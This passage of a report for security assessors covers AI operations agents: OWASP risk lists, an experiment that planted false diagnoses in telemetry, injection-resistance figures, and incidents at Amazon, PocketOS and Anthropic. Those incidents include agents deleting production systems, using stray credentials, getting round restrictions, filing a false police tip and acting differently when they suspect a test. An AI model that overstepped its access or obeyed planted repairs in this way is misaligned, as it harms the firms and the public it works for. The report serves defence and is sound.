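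| Sensitive information disclosure | The agent quotes a failed payment, with the account number, in a channel that 40 people read | A filter removes account numbers before the agent sees the log |
| Excessive agency; identity and privilege abuse | The agent confuses two similar names and restarts the wrong application | The cloud platform lets the account restart prod-api only |
| Unbounded consumption | The agent answers a memory shortage by starting another copy of prod-api. That copy fills up too, and the agent repeats the repair until the cluster, the group of machines the bank's services share, has no memory left for other payment services | The cluster enforces a maximum number of copies, and the harness stops after two repairs in an hour |
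| Misinformation | The agent blames a memory leak when the real cause is a flood of retries, and each restart sets off more of them | The release system restarts one copy first and halts if errors rise |
| Memory and context poisoning | The agent copies a false "approved fix" from a ticket into its incident notes and relies on it three months later | An engineer approves each note before the agent can reuse it |
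| Cascading failures | A restart drops connections, which triggers alerts in three other applications, and their agents restart those as well | One shared limit covers simultaneous changes by all agents |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A fluent summary leaves out that the restart will interrupt payments in progress | The approval screen takes the command and its known side effects from the bank's own records |

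OWASP's account of unbounded consumption focuses on attackers who trigger expensive computation with little effort. An agent that operates infrastructure can also trigger it at its own employer's expense. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security, also interviewed by ReversingLabs, describes how one request can become dozens or hundreds of operations as the agent retries failed steps, which ties up cloud infrastructure and worsens service for everyone else. He recommends limits on steps, tool calls and running time, as well as circuit breakers, which halt activity automatically when it passes a threshold.

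Even a read-only agent needs such limits. If it repeatedly runs wide searches over the logs during an outage, it can slow the log store just when engineers need it. Unbounded consumption rose four places on the 2026 list and excessive agency rose three, although several press accounts describe excessive agency as the biggest climber.

### What the lists leave out

OWASP's ranking averages over many applications, so an entry's rank is not its probability in any one of them. The risk to a particular application depends on who can reach it and what it can do. If a hospital's agent reads only numerical measurements, prompt injection through its telemetry is a small risk, wherever prompt injection ranks on the list. A low-ranked entry can be the main concern in a particular design.

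The lists also contain little about outages caused by well-meant repairs. The entries on misinformation, excessive agency and cascading failures each cover part of the problem, but an assessor can't learn from them whether prod-api can survive a restart at noon on payday, or how long its cache takes to refill. The people who run the service know these things, so the assessor needs to trace the paths with them.

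The entries do not cover data locality either. Sensitive information disclosure concerns data that reaches someone through an unauthorised channel. If the bank has a contract with the model's supplier, the supplier is an authorised recipient, but the transfer may still be unlawful if the supplier processes log lines in a country where the bank is not allowed to send them.

Audit evidence is missing for a similar reason. An entry describes what can go wrong, but an auditor wants proof of what happened and who allowed it. STRIDE's repudiation category comes closer to covering this than most OWASP entries. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* states that neither list is a compliance framework, though an organisation can map both to frameworks that are.

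The most serious omission from the lists is attacks that chain several risks together. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang give the example of an instruction injected through a poisoned document and disguised with unusual characters, which makes the model reveal its system prompt and then call a tool with too many permissions. That one attack involves at least four entries. The attack that compromised Cline's release similarly moved from a bug report through a shared cache to a publishing key. A team that rates each entry separately could score every step as moderate and miss that together they lead to production. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang object more generally that such lists provide names for attacks, while developers also need to know which trust boundary failed and what authority the model had at the time.

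The lists are meant to help assessors cover risks that are easy to forget, and to give a bank, its supplier and its auditor one name for each problem. An appendix to OWASP's 2026 edition maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS, which saves work for anyone who reports to more than one authority. OWASP's contributors also know that the risks overlap. According to Invicti, the document advises building the surrounding system so that "nothing important breaks" when someone fools the model, and doing so requires knowledge of the particular system.

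This defence holds for the lists themselves, but the criticism still applies to a supplier or risk team that presents twenty ticked boxes as an assessment. A quick way to check whether they have done more than tick boxes is to pick one box and ask where the input enters, which action it could reach and what stops it.

### Whether control frameworks fill the gaps

Several organisations are trying to move from naming risks to specifying controls. The *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* launched independently in May 2026 and has since been donated to OWASP. It describes how an agent platform can provide hooks, which are points where outside software inspects a step before it happens. It also describes how an organisation can enforce its policies through these hooks, so that the same policy should work on different vendors' agents.

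This would give the bank a place to put an independent control. The bank would still have to write the policy and make sure that no path bypasses the hooks, as the route through the coding agent might. Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification with the same initials and a similar purpose, so a contract for "ACS support" should specify which one it covers.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage in its work on agents. Its Special Publication 800-53 is a large catalogue of security and privacy controls, written for federal systems and widely used elsewhere. An overlay selects and adapts controls from the catalogue for one kind of system. In August 2025, NIST (2025) proposed overlays for AI, including separate ones for single agents and groups of agents. By 20 October 2026, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence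 Systems*, it had released its concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, but no draft for agents.

The project changed its name that day from COSAiS to COSIS, after an executive order told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", so assessors will see both names. NIST has not yet published its agent overlay, so assessors cannot verify a supplier's claim to comply with it. Until NIST publishes it, an organisation can apply the ordinary 800-53 controls on access, logging and configuration changes to the agent's account and to the systems it accesses.

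Financial firms have a more complete resource in the AI Governance Framework from FINOS, the Fintech Open Source Foundation, where banks and technology companies develop shared tools. In *AI Governance Framework v1 Released*, Eberhardt (2025) announced a first version with 34 risks and mitigations, mapped to the OWASP list, the EU's AI Act and guidance from US bank examiners, among others. In November 2025, FINOS released version 2.0, which added a catalogue of agent risks with six new risk-mitigation pairs.

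The framework narrows some of the gaps. It pairs each agent risk with a mitigation, which gives a threat modeller a candidate for step four, and its regulatory mappings give an auditor a place to start. FINOS also has a taxonomy that classifies systems by architecture and data handling, so that controls can be stricter for systems that do more. The taxonomy takes some account of the deployment, which a single ranking cannot do.

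No shared catalogue contains the facts of one bank, such as the chance that a customer's text reaches its agent, the effect of restarting a particular application, or the records that prove who approved the restart. Carter and Ellison (2026), in *AI and Open Source in Financial Services*, a report from FINOS and the Linux Foundation, argue that traditional risk frameworks are not equipped for the speed at which firms deploy agents. FINOS also has to keep its own catalogue current, because version 2.0 predates both current OWASP lists. Hospitals and public bodies can borrow most of the catalogue's technical entries, but they will need to replace the financial mappings with their own.

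## Attacks through logs, tickets and tools

Error messages are one of several places where an outsider's words enter telemetry. When someone requests a web page that doesn't exist, the server usually records the requested address, the page they claim to have come from and the name of their browser, all supplied by the visitor's software. A failed login adds the username the visitor tried. Cloud storage has the same weakness. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) notes that whoever requests a stored file chooses the name that appears in the record, and that the provider ought to record it faithfully.

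Protecting logs from tampering therefore doesn't help, because the log is accurate. Strict formatting prevents log injection, an older attack that forges entries by breaking the log's format, but it doesn't stop text that stays inside its own field from reaching the model.

### From a failed request to a harmful repair

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, tested how far an outsider could exploit this. AIOps is short for AI for IT operations. The attacker in the study has access only to the public website. They do not know which model or agent the company uses, which fields it logs, or whether a person approves repairs. They can learn a little from ordinary scanning, such as the web server's version.

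The attack has five steps:

1. A program explores the site and lists every place that accepts input.
2. It sends faulty requests with the attacker's text in their fields. On one test application, 120 requests produced 29 telemetry records that contained the text.
3. The errors set off an alert, which starts the agent.
4. The agent collects telemetry about the errors, reads the planted text and adopts the repair it recommends.
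5. Once the repair is in place, the attacker exploits the weakness it created.

The attacker plants a plausible but false explanation of the errors, along with a matching repair. For example, the attacker might blame an incompatibility and recommend returning to an older version of the database that has a known security hole. The planted text provides the cause and fix that the agent was asked to find, without telling it to ignore its instructions. Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward-hacking, after the tendency of AI systems to take shortcuts that satisfy an objective without doing the intended work.

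The attacker deliberately triggers an alert, which attackers normally avoid, because the alert leads the agent to the planted text. In the study, more than 100 failed requests within a minute triggered it. The attacker can also influence what the alert is about and write a matching explanation. An agent that inspects the system on a schedule can find the planted text without an alert. With scheduled inspection, the attack worked in 11 of 15 trials against the pairing of agent and model that had resisted best.

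### What the 180 trials found

The researchers tested every combination of three demonstration applications, two agent designs, two OpenAI models and three harmful repairs. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, rebuilding the application before each run. The attack succeeded in about 90% of the 180 trials.

| What varied | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, online shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
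| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Harmful repair | Downgrade to a version with known flaws 93%, untrusted source of software 88%, weaker security setting 88% |

The hotel system resisted best because an outsider could get text only into the web addresses in its traces, where the encoding of spaces and punctuation garbled the message. The paper also reports 13 failures in that system's 60 trials, which would make the rate 78%, but the difference matters little. A log format that happens to garble an attack is a weak defence, since the attacker can keep trying.

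A trial counted as a success if another model judged that the agent's final answer matched the attacker's repair. The researchers checked 20 of these judgements by hand and found no mistakes. The 90% is therefore the rate at which agents chose a harmful repair. In propose mode, an engineer would still have had to approve the repair before it was applied. The applications also had no real fault during the trials, so the agents had no true explanation to weigh against the false one. The rate might be lower during a real outage at a live company, but an attacker can wait for a time when there isn't one.

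Ordinary injection text failed every time. The researchers took ten well-known phrasings, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions, and delivered them in the same way to the combination that had been easiest to attack. The GPT-4o agent identified the text as malicious in just over half of the attempts, although it had accepted a false diagnosis.

### Why detectors and reviewers miss a false diagnosis

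Companies sell injection detectors, which are classifiers that scan text before a model reads it. Pasquini and colleagues ran three detectors on every line their agents received. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed every planted line, and DataSentinel, a research system, caught 15%. None of the three raised a false alarm.

Detectors of this kind look for text that tries to override instructions or change the task. A log line that attributes errors to an old software version does neither, and an engineer might write the same thing in a genuine note. The danger depends on who wrote the line, and a detector cannot determine that from the wording.

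Log formatting can also hide planted commands from filters, as Shah found in tests on cloud logs in April 2026. Microsoft's detector caught one of 32 planted commands and Google Cloud's Model Armor caught none, but both recognised the same commands without the surrounding timestamps, error levels and other log formatting. Amazon's equivalent did not inspect the results of tool calls. A bank that buys such a filter should ask the supplier for test results on log entries.

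The agents' behaviour in Pasquini and colleagues' tests suggests that human approval would catch fewer of these attacks than a bank might hope, although the study did not test human reviewers. The agents often made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one run, the planted text blamed the web server, and the agent looked up the exact server version in use and added it to its report. An engineer reading that report would have seen a correct detail about their own system, which makes the rest easier to believe.

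A summary can also mislead by leaving things out. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, summarised security logs in which an attacker had imitated the layout of a finished analysis. Without defences, 96% of the summaries omitted the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. These summaries did not include an explicit verdict that the entry was harmless, so software searching for one would have missed them.

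An engineer is more likely to notice the problem in the original log line, because a username field would not normally contain upgrade instructions. *Poisoning the Watchtower* recommends recording which field each piece of text came from and requiring the model to cite specific fields for any reassuring judgement. The bank's approval screen could show the log lines behind a diagnosis and highlight the parts that outsiders wrote.

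### AIOpsShield

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which removes outsiders' text before the agent reads it and makes no attempt to judge whether the text is malicious. This is possible because software writes telemetry in a limited set of formats, and because what users typed seldom matters to a diagnosis. The first four steps take place before the agent goes into service:

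1. A program lists every place where the application accepts input, and developers add any that it missed.
2. The program sends requests with a unique marker word in their fields, using the same tool as the attack.
3. It searches all logs, metrics and traces for the marker. Wherever the marker appears, an outsider could have put text.
4. An LLM writes a template for each kind of log entry that contained the marker. The template is a pattern that separates the fixed wording from the parts that vary. The program tests the template on examples, and the researchers advise a manual check as well.
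5. While the agent is running, the shield compares each telemetry entry with the templates and replaces the outsider's text with a neutral label, such as "User 12".

The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused fifty errors. Engineers can still read the original entry.

The setup produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel system and 132 for the shop. The researchers then repeated their attacks with the shield in place, and every one failed. The shield seemed to affect ordinary work only slightly. In 36 runs on genuine faults with no attacker, the agent succeeded 18 times without the shield and 17 times with it.

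That comparison is too small to reveal a modest loss. It also covered only faults unrelated to what customers typed, such as a wrong port number or a missing database user. If a fault does depend on that text, such as a payment form crashing whenever a surname contains an apostrophe, the label hides the evidence, and an engineer will have to look at the original log.

The perfect record against attacks depends on the templates covering every entry an outsider can influence, because an entry that matches no template reaches the agent unchanged. A new release of prod-api might add an error message that quotes the customer, and that message would stay unprotected until someone repeated the setup. The bank could instead withhold entries that match no template, though this would also withhold some useful ones.

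The researchers also designed their attacks before the shield existed and did not adapt them to it. A determined attacker might look for text that a template fails to match or an input the setup missed. Pasquini and colleagues reply that defenders can read their own source code and so should find these gaps first. This argument is fair for a bank's own software but weaker for a product whose code the bank has never seen.

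The shield does not stop an outsider from setting off an alert with a flood of errors. In many of the trials where ordinary injection text failed, the agent proposed a repair for the flood. The bank therefore still needs limits on what the agent may change.

### What models from 2026 resist

The study's models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones resist injection far better, so its 90% success rate is out of date. Developers publish their own measurements in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra resisted 99.79% of the company's automated indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Indirect attacks remain harder to stop than those delivered directly through chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Sol failed on 3.77% of indirect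 attacks but only about 0.05% of direct ones.

OpenAI attributes much of the improvement to GPT-Red, a model it trains to attack other models and then uses to train the ones it sells. Since OpenAI's in-house tests also use GPT-Red, they may overstate how well a model trained against it resists other attacks. Attacks from outside OpenAI are better evidence, and Gray Swan, a security company, collects them through public competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one of these competitions in a paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies.

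The table shows how often attackers succeeded at least once within the stated number of attempts. OpenAI published the GPT figures. The figures for Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat's account of that model's February 2026 system card.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacker succeeded |
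|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, OpenAI's selection | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, OpenAI's selection | 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, Anthropic's selection | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, Anthropic's selection | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding agent | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent operating a screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent operating a screen, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |

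The two companies used different sets of attacks, so the table does not show whose model is safer, but it does show rapid progress within each company. The rows for Opus 4.6 show why a single rate for a model can mislead, because the model resisted every attack in one setting and was unreliable in another. Even with safeguards on, attacks on the screen-operating agent succeeded 57.1% of the time by the 200th attempt. Repeated attempts are a particular concern for logs, since an outsider can send thousands of failed requests with almost no effort or expense.

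*The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, July 2026) showed that a coding agent using Claude Fable 5 could still run untrusted code when asked only to summarise a project, though it seemed more resistant than one using Opus 4.8.

Shah's tests are closer to infrastructure operations than Gray Swan's scenarios, which cover coding, tool use and computer use. Shah gave eight models cloud logs containing planted commands, many disguised as official repair steps, and tools that appeared to carry out whatever the models requested. When the prompt allowed them to investigate and fix problems, the models ran the planted command word for word in between 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 86% (Llama 3.3 70B) of trials.

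Sonnet never ran the planted command, but in 19% of trials it ran another command that Shah's rough pattern-matching classed as dangerous. It ran no such commands on harmless logs, so the planted text had apparently still influenced the model.

Shah also told the models to report their findings and make no repairs. Every model except Llama then ran the planted command in less than 2% of trials, while Llama still ran it in 30%. This favours read mode, provided that the agent's permissions, and not just the prompt, enforce it.

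The differences between models matter to organisations that run an open model on their own servers to keep data in the country. A bank that chose Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, for this reason would take on a much larger injection risk. Kimi K2.5, a newer open model, ran the planted command in 12% of trials.

### Tickets and chat

Neutral labels cannot protect an agent that reads support tickets, because the agent needs to read the outsider's text. A ticket may also start the agent directly, which lets the ticket's author choose when the agent runs and what text it reads. The chain of events that led to the unauthorised release of Cline's software began with an agent that read bug reports from any GitHub user. Email carries the same risk. Shah cites EchoLeak, an emailed injection that reached an LLM product already in commercial use.

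Newer models resist hostile messages well in some settings. Willison (2026) described a public challenge in which people emailed an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 and tried to make it reveal a secret. Nobody had succeeded after 6,000 attempts. The assistant had instructions not to reveal credentials, run commands or send data elsewhere in response to anything in an email.

The bank cannot copy that rule in full, because a ticket reporting that prod-api is slow is supposed to prompt an investigation and perhaps a restart. But the bank can let tickets start an investigation and still require the diagnosis to be based on measurements that outsiders cannot write, such as the cloud platform's memory reading. An "approved fix" that appears only in a ticket would then not count as evidence.

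Internal chat is easier to control in one respect, because the platform identifies the account that sent each message and the harness can accept requests only from the engineers on duty. This check does not help when an engineer pastes in a customer's message, so the agent should treat the pasted text as coming from the customer.

### Altered tools and poisoned memory

A tool's description and built-in prompts reach the model as part of its own setup, which can make the model more likely to follow them than instructions in logs or tickets, which are recognisable as outside material. Shah cites a case involving the code editor extension for Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's AI assistant for programmers. An attacker inserted a prompt into the extension that told the AI to delete stored data, shut down servers and remove user accounts. Customers who installed that version had chosen a genuine product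 from a supplier they trusted.

Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that AIOpsShield would not stop a malicious tool, because the tool's text does not arrive through the application's telemetry. OWASP lists this risk under the agentic supply chain. The bank can keep each connector it uses at a set version and, before installing a new one, have an engineer compare its prompts and tool descriptions with the old ones. This takes more work than an automatic update and delays security fixes, so the bank needs a quick route for urgent ones.

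Poisoned memory can cause harm long after the attack. When an agent reuses a false diagnosis from its incident notes, the current logs may contain nothing suspicious, so sanitising them does not help.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that picks software libraries based on how often each has worked before. An attacker sends false reports that a secure encryption library keeps failing and that a malicious library succeeds. The agent then recommends the malicious library to other users. The example shows how memory poisoning could work, but not how common it is.

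No single report in the example contains an instruction, so a filter that examines reports one at a time would find nothing wrong. The paper recommends looking for patterns across reports, such as one customer who accounts for 90% of a tool's failures. It also recommends comparing the events that clients sent with those that arrived, and checking whether anyone has changed the definition of success. For prod-api, the bank could store the source of each diagnosis with the incident note. If engineers later discover a ticket was malicious, they can find and delete every note that relied on it.

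## Agents that exceed their task without an attacker

An operations agent can also cause serious damage when nobody has tampered with its inputs. Misinformation, which ranked near the top of OWASP's incident records, needs no attacker. In two well-known failures, one at Amazon and one at a small software company, an agent deleted part of a live system during routine work. Nobody has reported an attacker in either case.

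### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had a failure in Cost Explorer, the tool that shows customers what they are spending. The failure was in one AWS region, which Particle.news' *AWS Rebuts Report That AI Agent Kiro Caused 13-Hour Outage* places in mainland China. The Financial Times later reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to the system. The Standard relayed this account, and Amazon published a reply the day after the Financial Times report appeared. The two versions differ as follows.

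| | Financial Times, citing employees | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Engineers let the agent resolve an issue without intervening | No details |
| Permissions | The agent could change the live environment | The engineer's role had broader permissions than expected |
| Action | Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | No details in the published reply |
| Damage | A 13-hour interruption to a system that customers use | A "brief" interruption to one service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
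| Recovery | Service returned after about 13 hours | No duration or method |
| Missing control | A person who could have stopped the deletion | Correct access settings. Amazon has since required peer review for production access |

Outsiders cannot settle the matter from documents. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the newspaper relied on four unnamed people, and AWS never released its internal report.

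Amazon and the employees agree that an AI tool was involved, but they disagree about the cause and about whether there was a second outage. Gizmodo reports that Amazon called the tool's involvement a "coincidence". Employees described an earlier outage involving Amazon Q Developer, while Amazon says it is "entirely false" that a second event affected AWS. Both could be right if the earlier outage was in an internal system, which would fit Gizmodo's report that it affected no customer-facing AWS service.

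If the agent was at fault, an assessor has to examine how it chooses a repair. Rebuilding an environment from scratch is often a sensible way to clear a fault in a test system, but rebuilding a live system interrupts everyone using it. The assessor would test whether the agent prefers the smallest repair that works.

If access was the cause, the assessor should examine the roles the agent can use, which requires no knowledge of AI. The check should include the roles of the engineers who start the agent, because an agent that runs under an engineer's role inherits every permission that engineer has accumulated over the years.

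Amazon argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem with the same role. This is true, but it only explains why the deletion was possible. An engineer who knows that customers depend on a service will rarely delete it to clear a fault, but an agent may treat deletion as the quickest way to get a clean result. The role determined the worst possible outcome, and the agent's behaviour affected how likely it was. A bank should fix the role's permissions first, because that works with any model, but it still needs to know how the agent behaves before allowing act mode.

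Amazon's explanation also doesn't account for why Kiro's authorisation step failed to prevent the deletion. In *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, the company says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had overly broad permissions. These are separate settings, as they are in Microsoft's product, and the excess permissions explain only how the deletion could succeed. Either somebody approved the deletion or the agent was working without asking. The employee's statement that engineers let the agent work "without intervention" suggests that it wasn't asking. An assessor who is told that a similar incident was "user error" should ask for the approval record.

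The new peer review could address both explanations, depending on how it works. The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access. If a colleague only approves the access at the start, the agent can still choose to delete something later.

### PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 it was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its systems ran on Railway, a cloud provider. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April.

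Most of what is publicly known comes from an account by the company's founder, Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Other sources support some details. Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* covers Railway's response, and TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* differs from Crane's account on one point. In the table, "staging" means a copy of the system kept for testing, and a "volume" is a unit of cloud storage similar to a disk.

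| | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Routine work in staging, where the agent's credentials did not match | Crane's account. TechSpot describes an agent working against live infrastructure |
| Permissions | The agent found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete production storage | Crane's account only |
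| Action | The agent deleted a production volume with a single request, which took nine seconds | Crane's account. Railway's recovery work supports the fact of a deletion but not the details |
| Damage | The production database and the backups on the same volume disappeared. Disruption lasted more than 30 hours | Crane's account, which the press repeated |
| Recovery | PocketOS got its data back | Several press reports, one of which cites Railway |
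| Missing control | A token limited to domains, a confirmation before deletion, and recent backups stored elsewhere | Inferred from Crane's account. Railway has since added a delay before deletion |

The difference between Crane's account and TechSpot's matters to an assessor. If PocketOS had deliberately given the agent production access, the case would resemble Amazon's. If Crane is right, PocketOS believed the agent was confined to staging, but a forgotten token gave it access beyond that. A bank that tests its agent "only in staging" could make the same mistake, which the credentials entry in the deployment record guards against.

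Many outlets covered the story, but they mostly repeated Crane's post, so their reports add little independent confirmation. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident database, has an AI-generated summary.

The "confession" in Crane's title is weaker evidence still. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken explicit rules against destructive actions. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* recommends taking such details "with a grain of salt". A model explaining an earlier action writes a plausible account from the text in its context, and it may get the reason wrong. The harness's log of tool calls is better evidence of what the agent did. The configuration files would show whether the rules existed.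 If they did, the case is another example of a written rule failing to guarantee compliance.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* confirms that the data was eventually recovered, so the early reports of permanent loss are out of date. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) estimated that the reconstruction would take weeks, but also reported that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion.

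Railway could therefore reverse the deletion, though PocketOS apparently could not. Crane's post had millions of views when Railway's chief executive stepped in, and a hospital can't rely on public attention in its recovery plan. A bank should treat an action as irreversible if only a supplier can undo it, unless the supplier is contractually required to do so within a stated time.

### Unintended actions on real websites

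More recent evidence comes from a developer's review of its own models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of action by Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
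- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of the model's own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal, but the behaviour still matters for operations, where agents constantly encounter restrictions that exist for a reason. The link-shortening case is a small example of the indirect reach described earlier, because the model got past a limit by sending its request through a service the limit did not cover.

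Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved homicide with a Philadelphia police form for tips from the public. It submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. The police said the tip was flagged as spam and never reached investigators.

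Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but, in the company's words, "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". A list of forbidden actions always has gaps, because its author has to think of each action beforehand. A list of permitted actions fails more safely, since anything the author forgot stays blocked. An agent that can operate a web page can usually also send something through it, so the inventory should record browsing as a way to act on other people's systems, not just to read them.

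Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable". It then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Many organisations that deploy agents will have less experience monitoring them than Anthropic. If a bank's assessment depends on staff noticing odd actions within minutes, the bank should test that assumption by planting a harmless action in the logs.

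### Why 3.1% is not a production rate

Developers also measure this behaviour using a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from everything outside it. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and recorded how often its models used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the results, which Anthropic released in November.

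| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The rate fell more than twelvefold between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, so the choice of model makes a large difference. This drop also means the PocketOS case, which involved a model from early 2026, may overstate how often current models would do the same. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 is too small to guide a purchase.

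It would be a mistake to read 3.1% as the share of a bank's incidents in which the agent will misuse a credential. That share depends on two quantities:

*rate per task = share of tasks that offer the opportunity × share of opportunities the agent takes*

An opportunity arises when the agent meets an obstacle and can reach a credential it should not use. The sandbox test estimates how often the agent takes such an opportunity, in scenarios designed to offer one. Suppose that one in 200 of a bank's tasks offers an opportunity and the agent takes 3.1% of them. It would misuse a credential in about one task in 6,500. If keys are left in configuration files and one task in ten offers an opportunity, the figure rises to about one in 320. These shares are invented, but they show that how the bank stores its credentials can matter as much as a large improvement in the model.

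The second quantity may also differ in production, because models increasingly recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own review of its audit transcripts, which found that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction.

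A model that suspects a test may behave more carefully than it would at work, which would make the 3.1% figure too low. It may instead take more risks because it believes that nothing is real, which would make the figure too high. Something like this happened in four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. Their instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. The models kept to the exercise and did not hide what they did, and in some cases they tried to stop.

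Belief in a simulation was only part of the explanation. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still attacked them while acknowledging a greater chance of harm. The company thinks such attacks are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack. That is reasonable for the attacks, but the milder behaviour of continuing despite a warning sign could easily occur during a repair.

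Monitoring of actual use avoids some of these problems and produces much smaller numbers. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and these actions were aimed at finishing the user's task. A completion is a single response from the model, and an investigation can take dozens. If each investigation took 50 responses, a rate of 0.01% would mean unwanted actions in roughly one investigation in 200. The figure for a bank could be far lower or higher, because Anthropic's number covers all sorts of work and includes only the actions its monitoring caught.

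Reported failure rates for a single model can differ widely. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's earlier Claude Mythos Preview, records destructive behaviour in 18–25% of tests in which researchers had pre-written the start of the model's response. Monitoring found the same model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. The two figures measure different behaviour, so their ratio is meaningless. A supplier who quotes either kind of figure should also state what counted as a failure, what the rate is a percentage of, and how the test gave the model an opportunity to fail.

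### An obstacle, a credential and no second decision

The PocketOS case has four parts that an assessor can look for elsewhere. The agent met an obstacle, it could reach a credential, the credential allowed a command that the company could not undo, and nobody had to confirm the command before it ran. If the newspaper's account is right, Amazon's case was similar, with an engineer's overly broad role in place of the PocketOS token.

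An agent can exceed its task without having aims of its own. Developers train agents to finish tasks, and much of their usefulness on unfamiliar faults comes from persisting after errors. But a refused request can mean either that something is broken or that somebody has deliberately forbidden the action, and the error message often looks the same in both cases. The September incidents and the monitoring of Mythos 5.1 both fit this explanation, because the models were pursuing work that people had given them.

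The last two parts were missing in the case of Anthropic's incident-response agent, described earlier. That agent also found a way round an obstacle, but a person reviewed the resulting code change before release, so the workaround did no damage.

The false police tip fits the four parts less well, because the form was open to anybody, so the model faced no obstacle and needed no credential. The four parts help find one common kind of failure, but an assessor still has to consider an agent that misunderstands its task or invents something to do.

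For prod-api, the search could start with the restart itself. Suppose the cloud platform refuses the agent's request because its token has expired. The assessor looks for other credentials the agent could use from where it is running, such as an administrator's key in an old script or an engineer's open session. The assessor then lists what each credential can do to production, whatever it was created for, and marks the commands that the bank could not reverse by itself. If one of those commands can run without an independent approval, the bank is exposed to a failure like the one at PocketOS. Removing the stray key, narrowing its permissions or adding an approval would each block that path, and the bank can make all of these changes before it knows how often the model would use such a key.

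## Identity, permissions and approval

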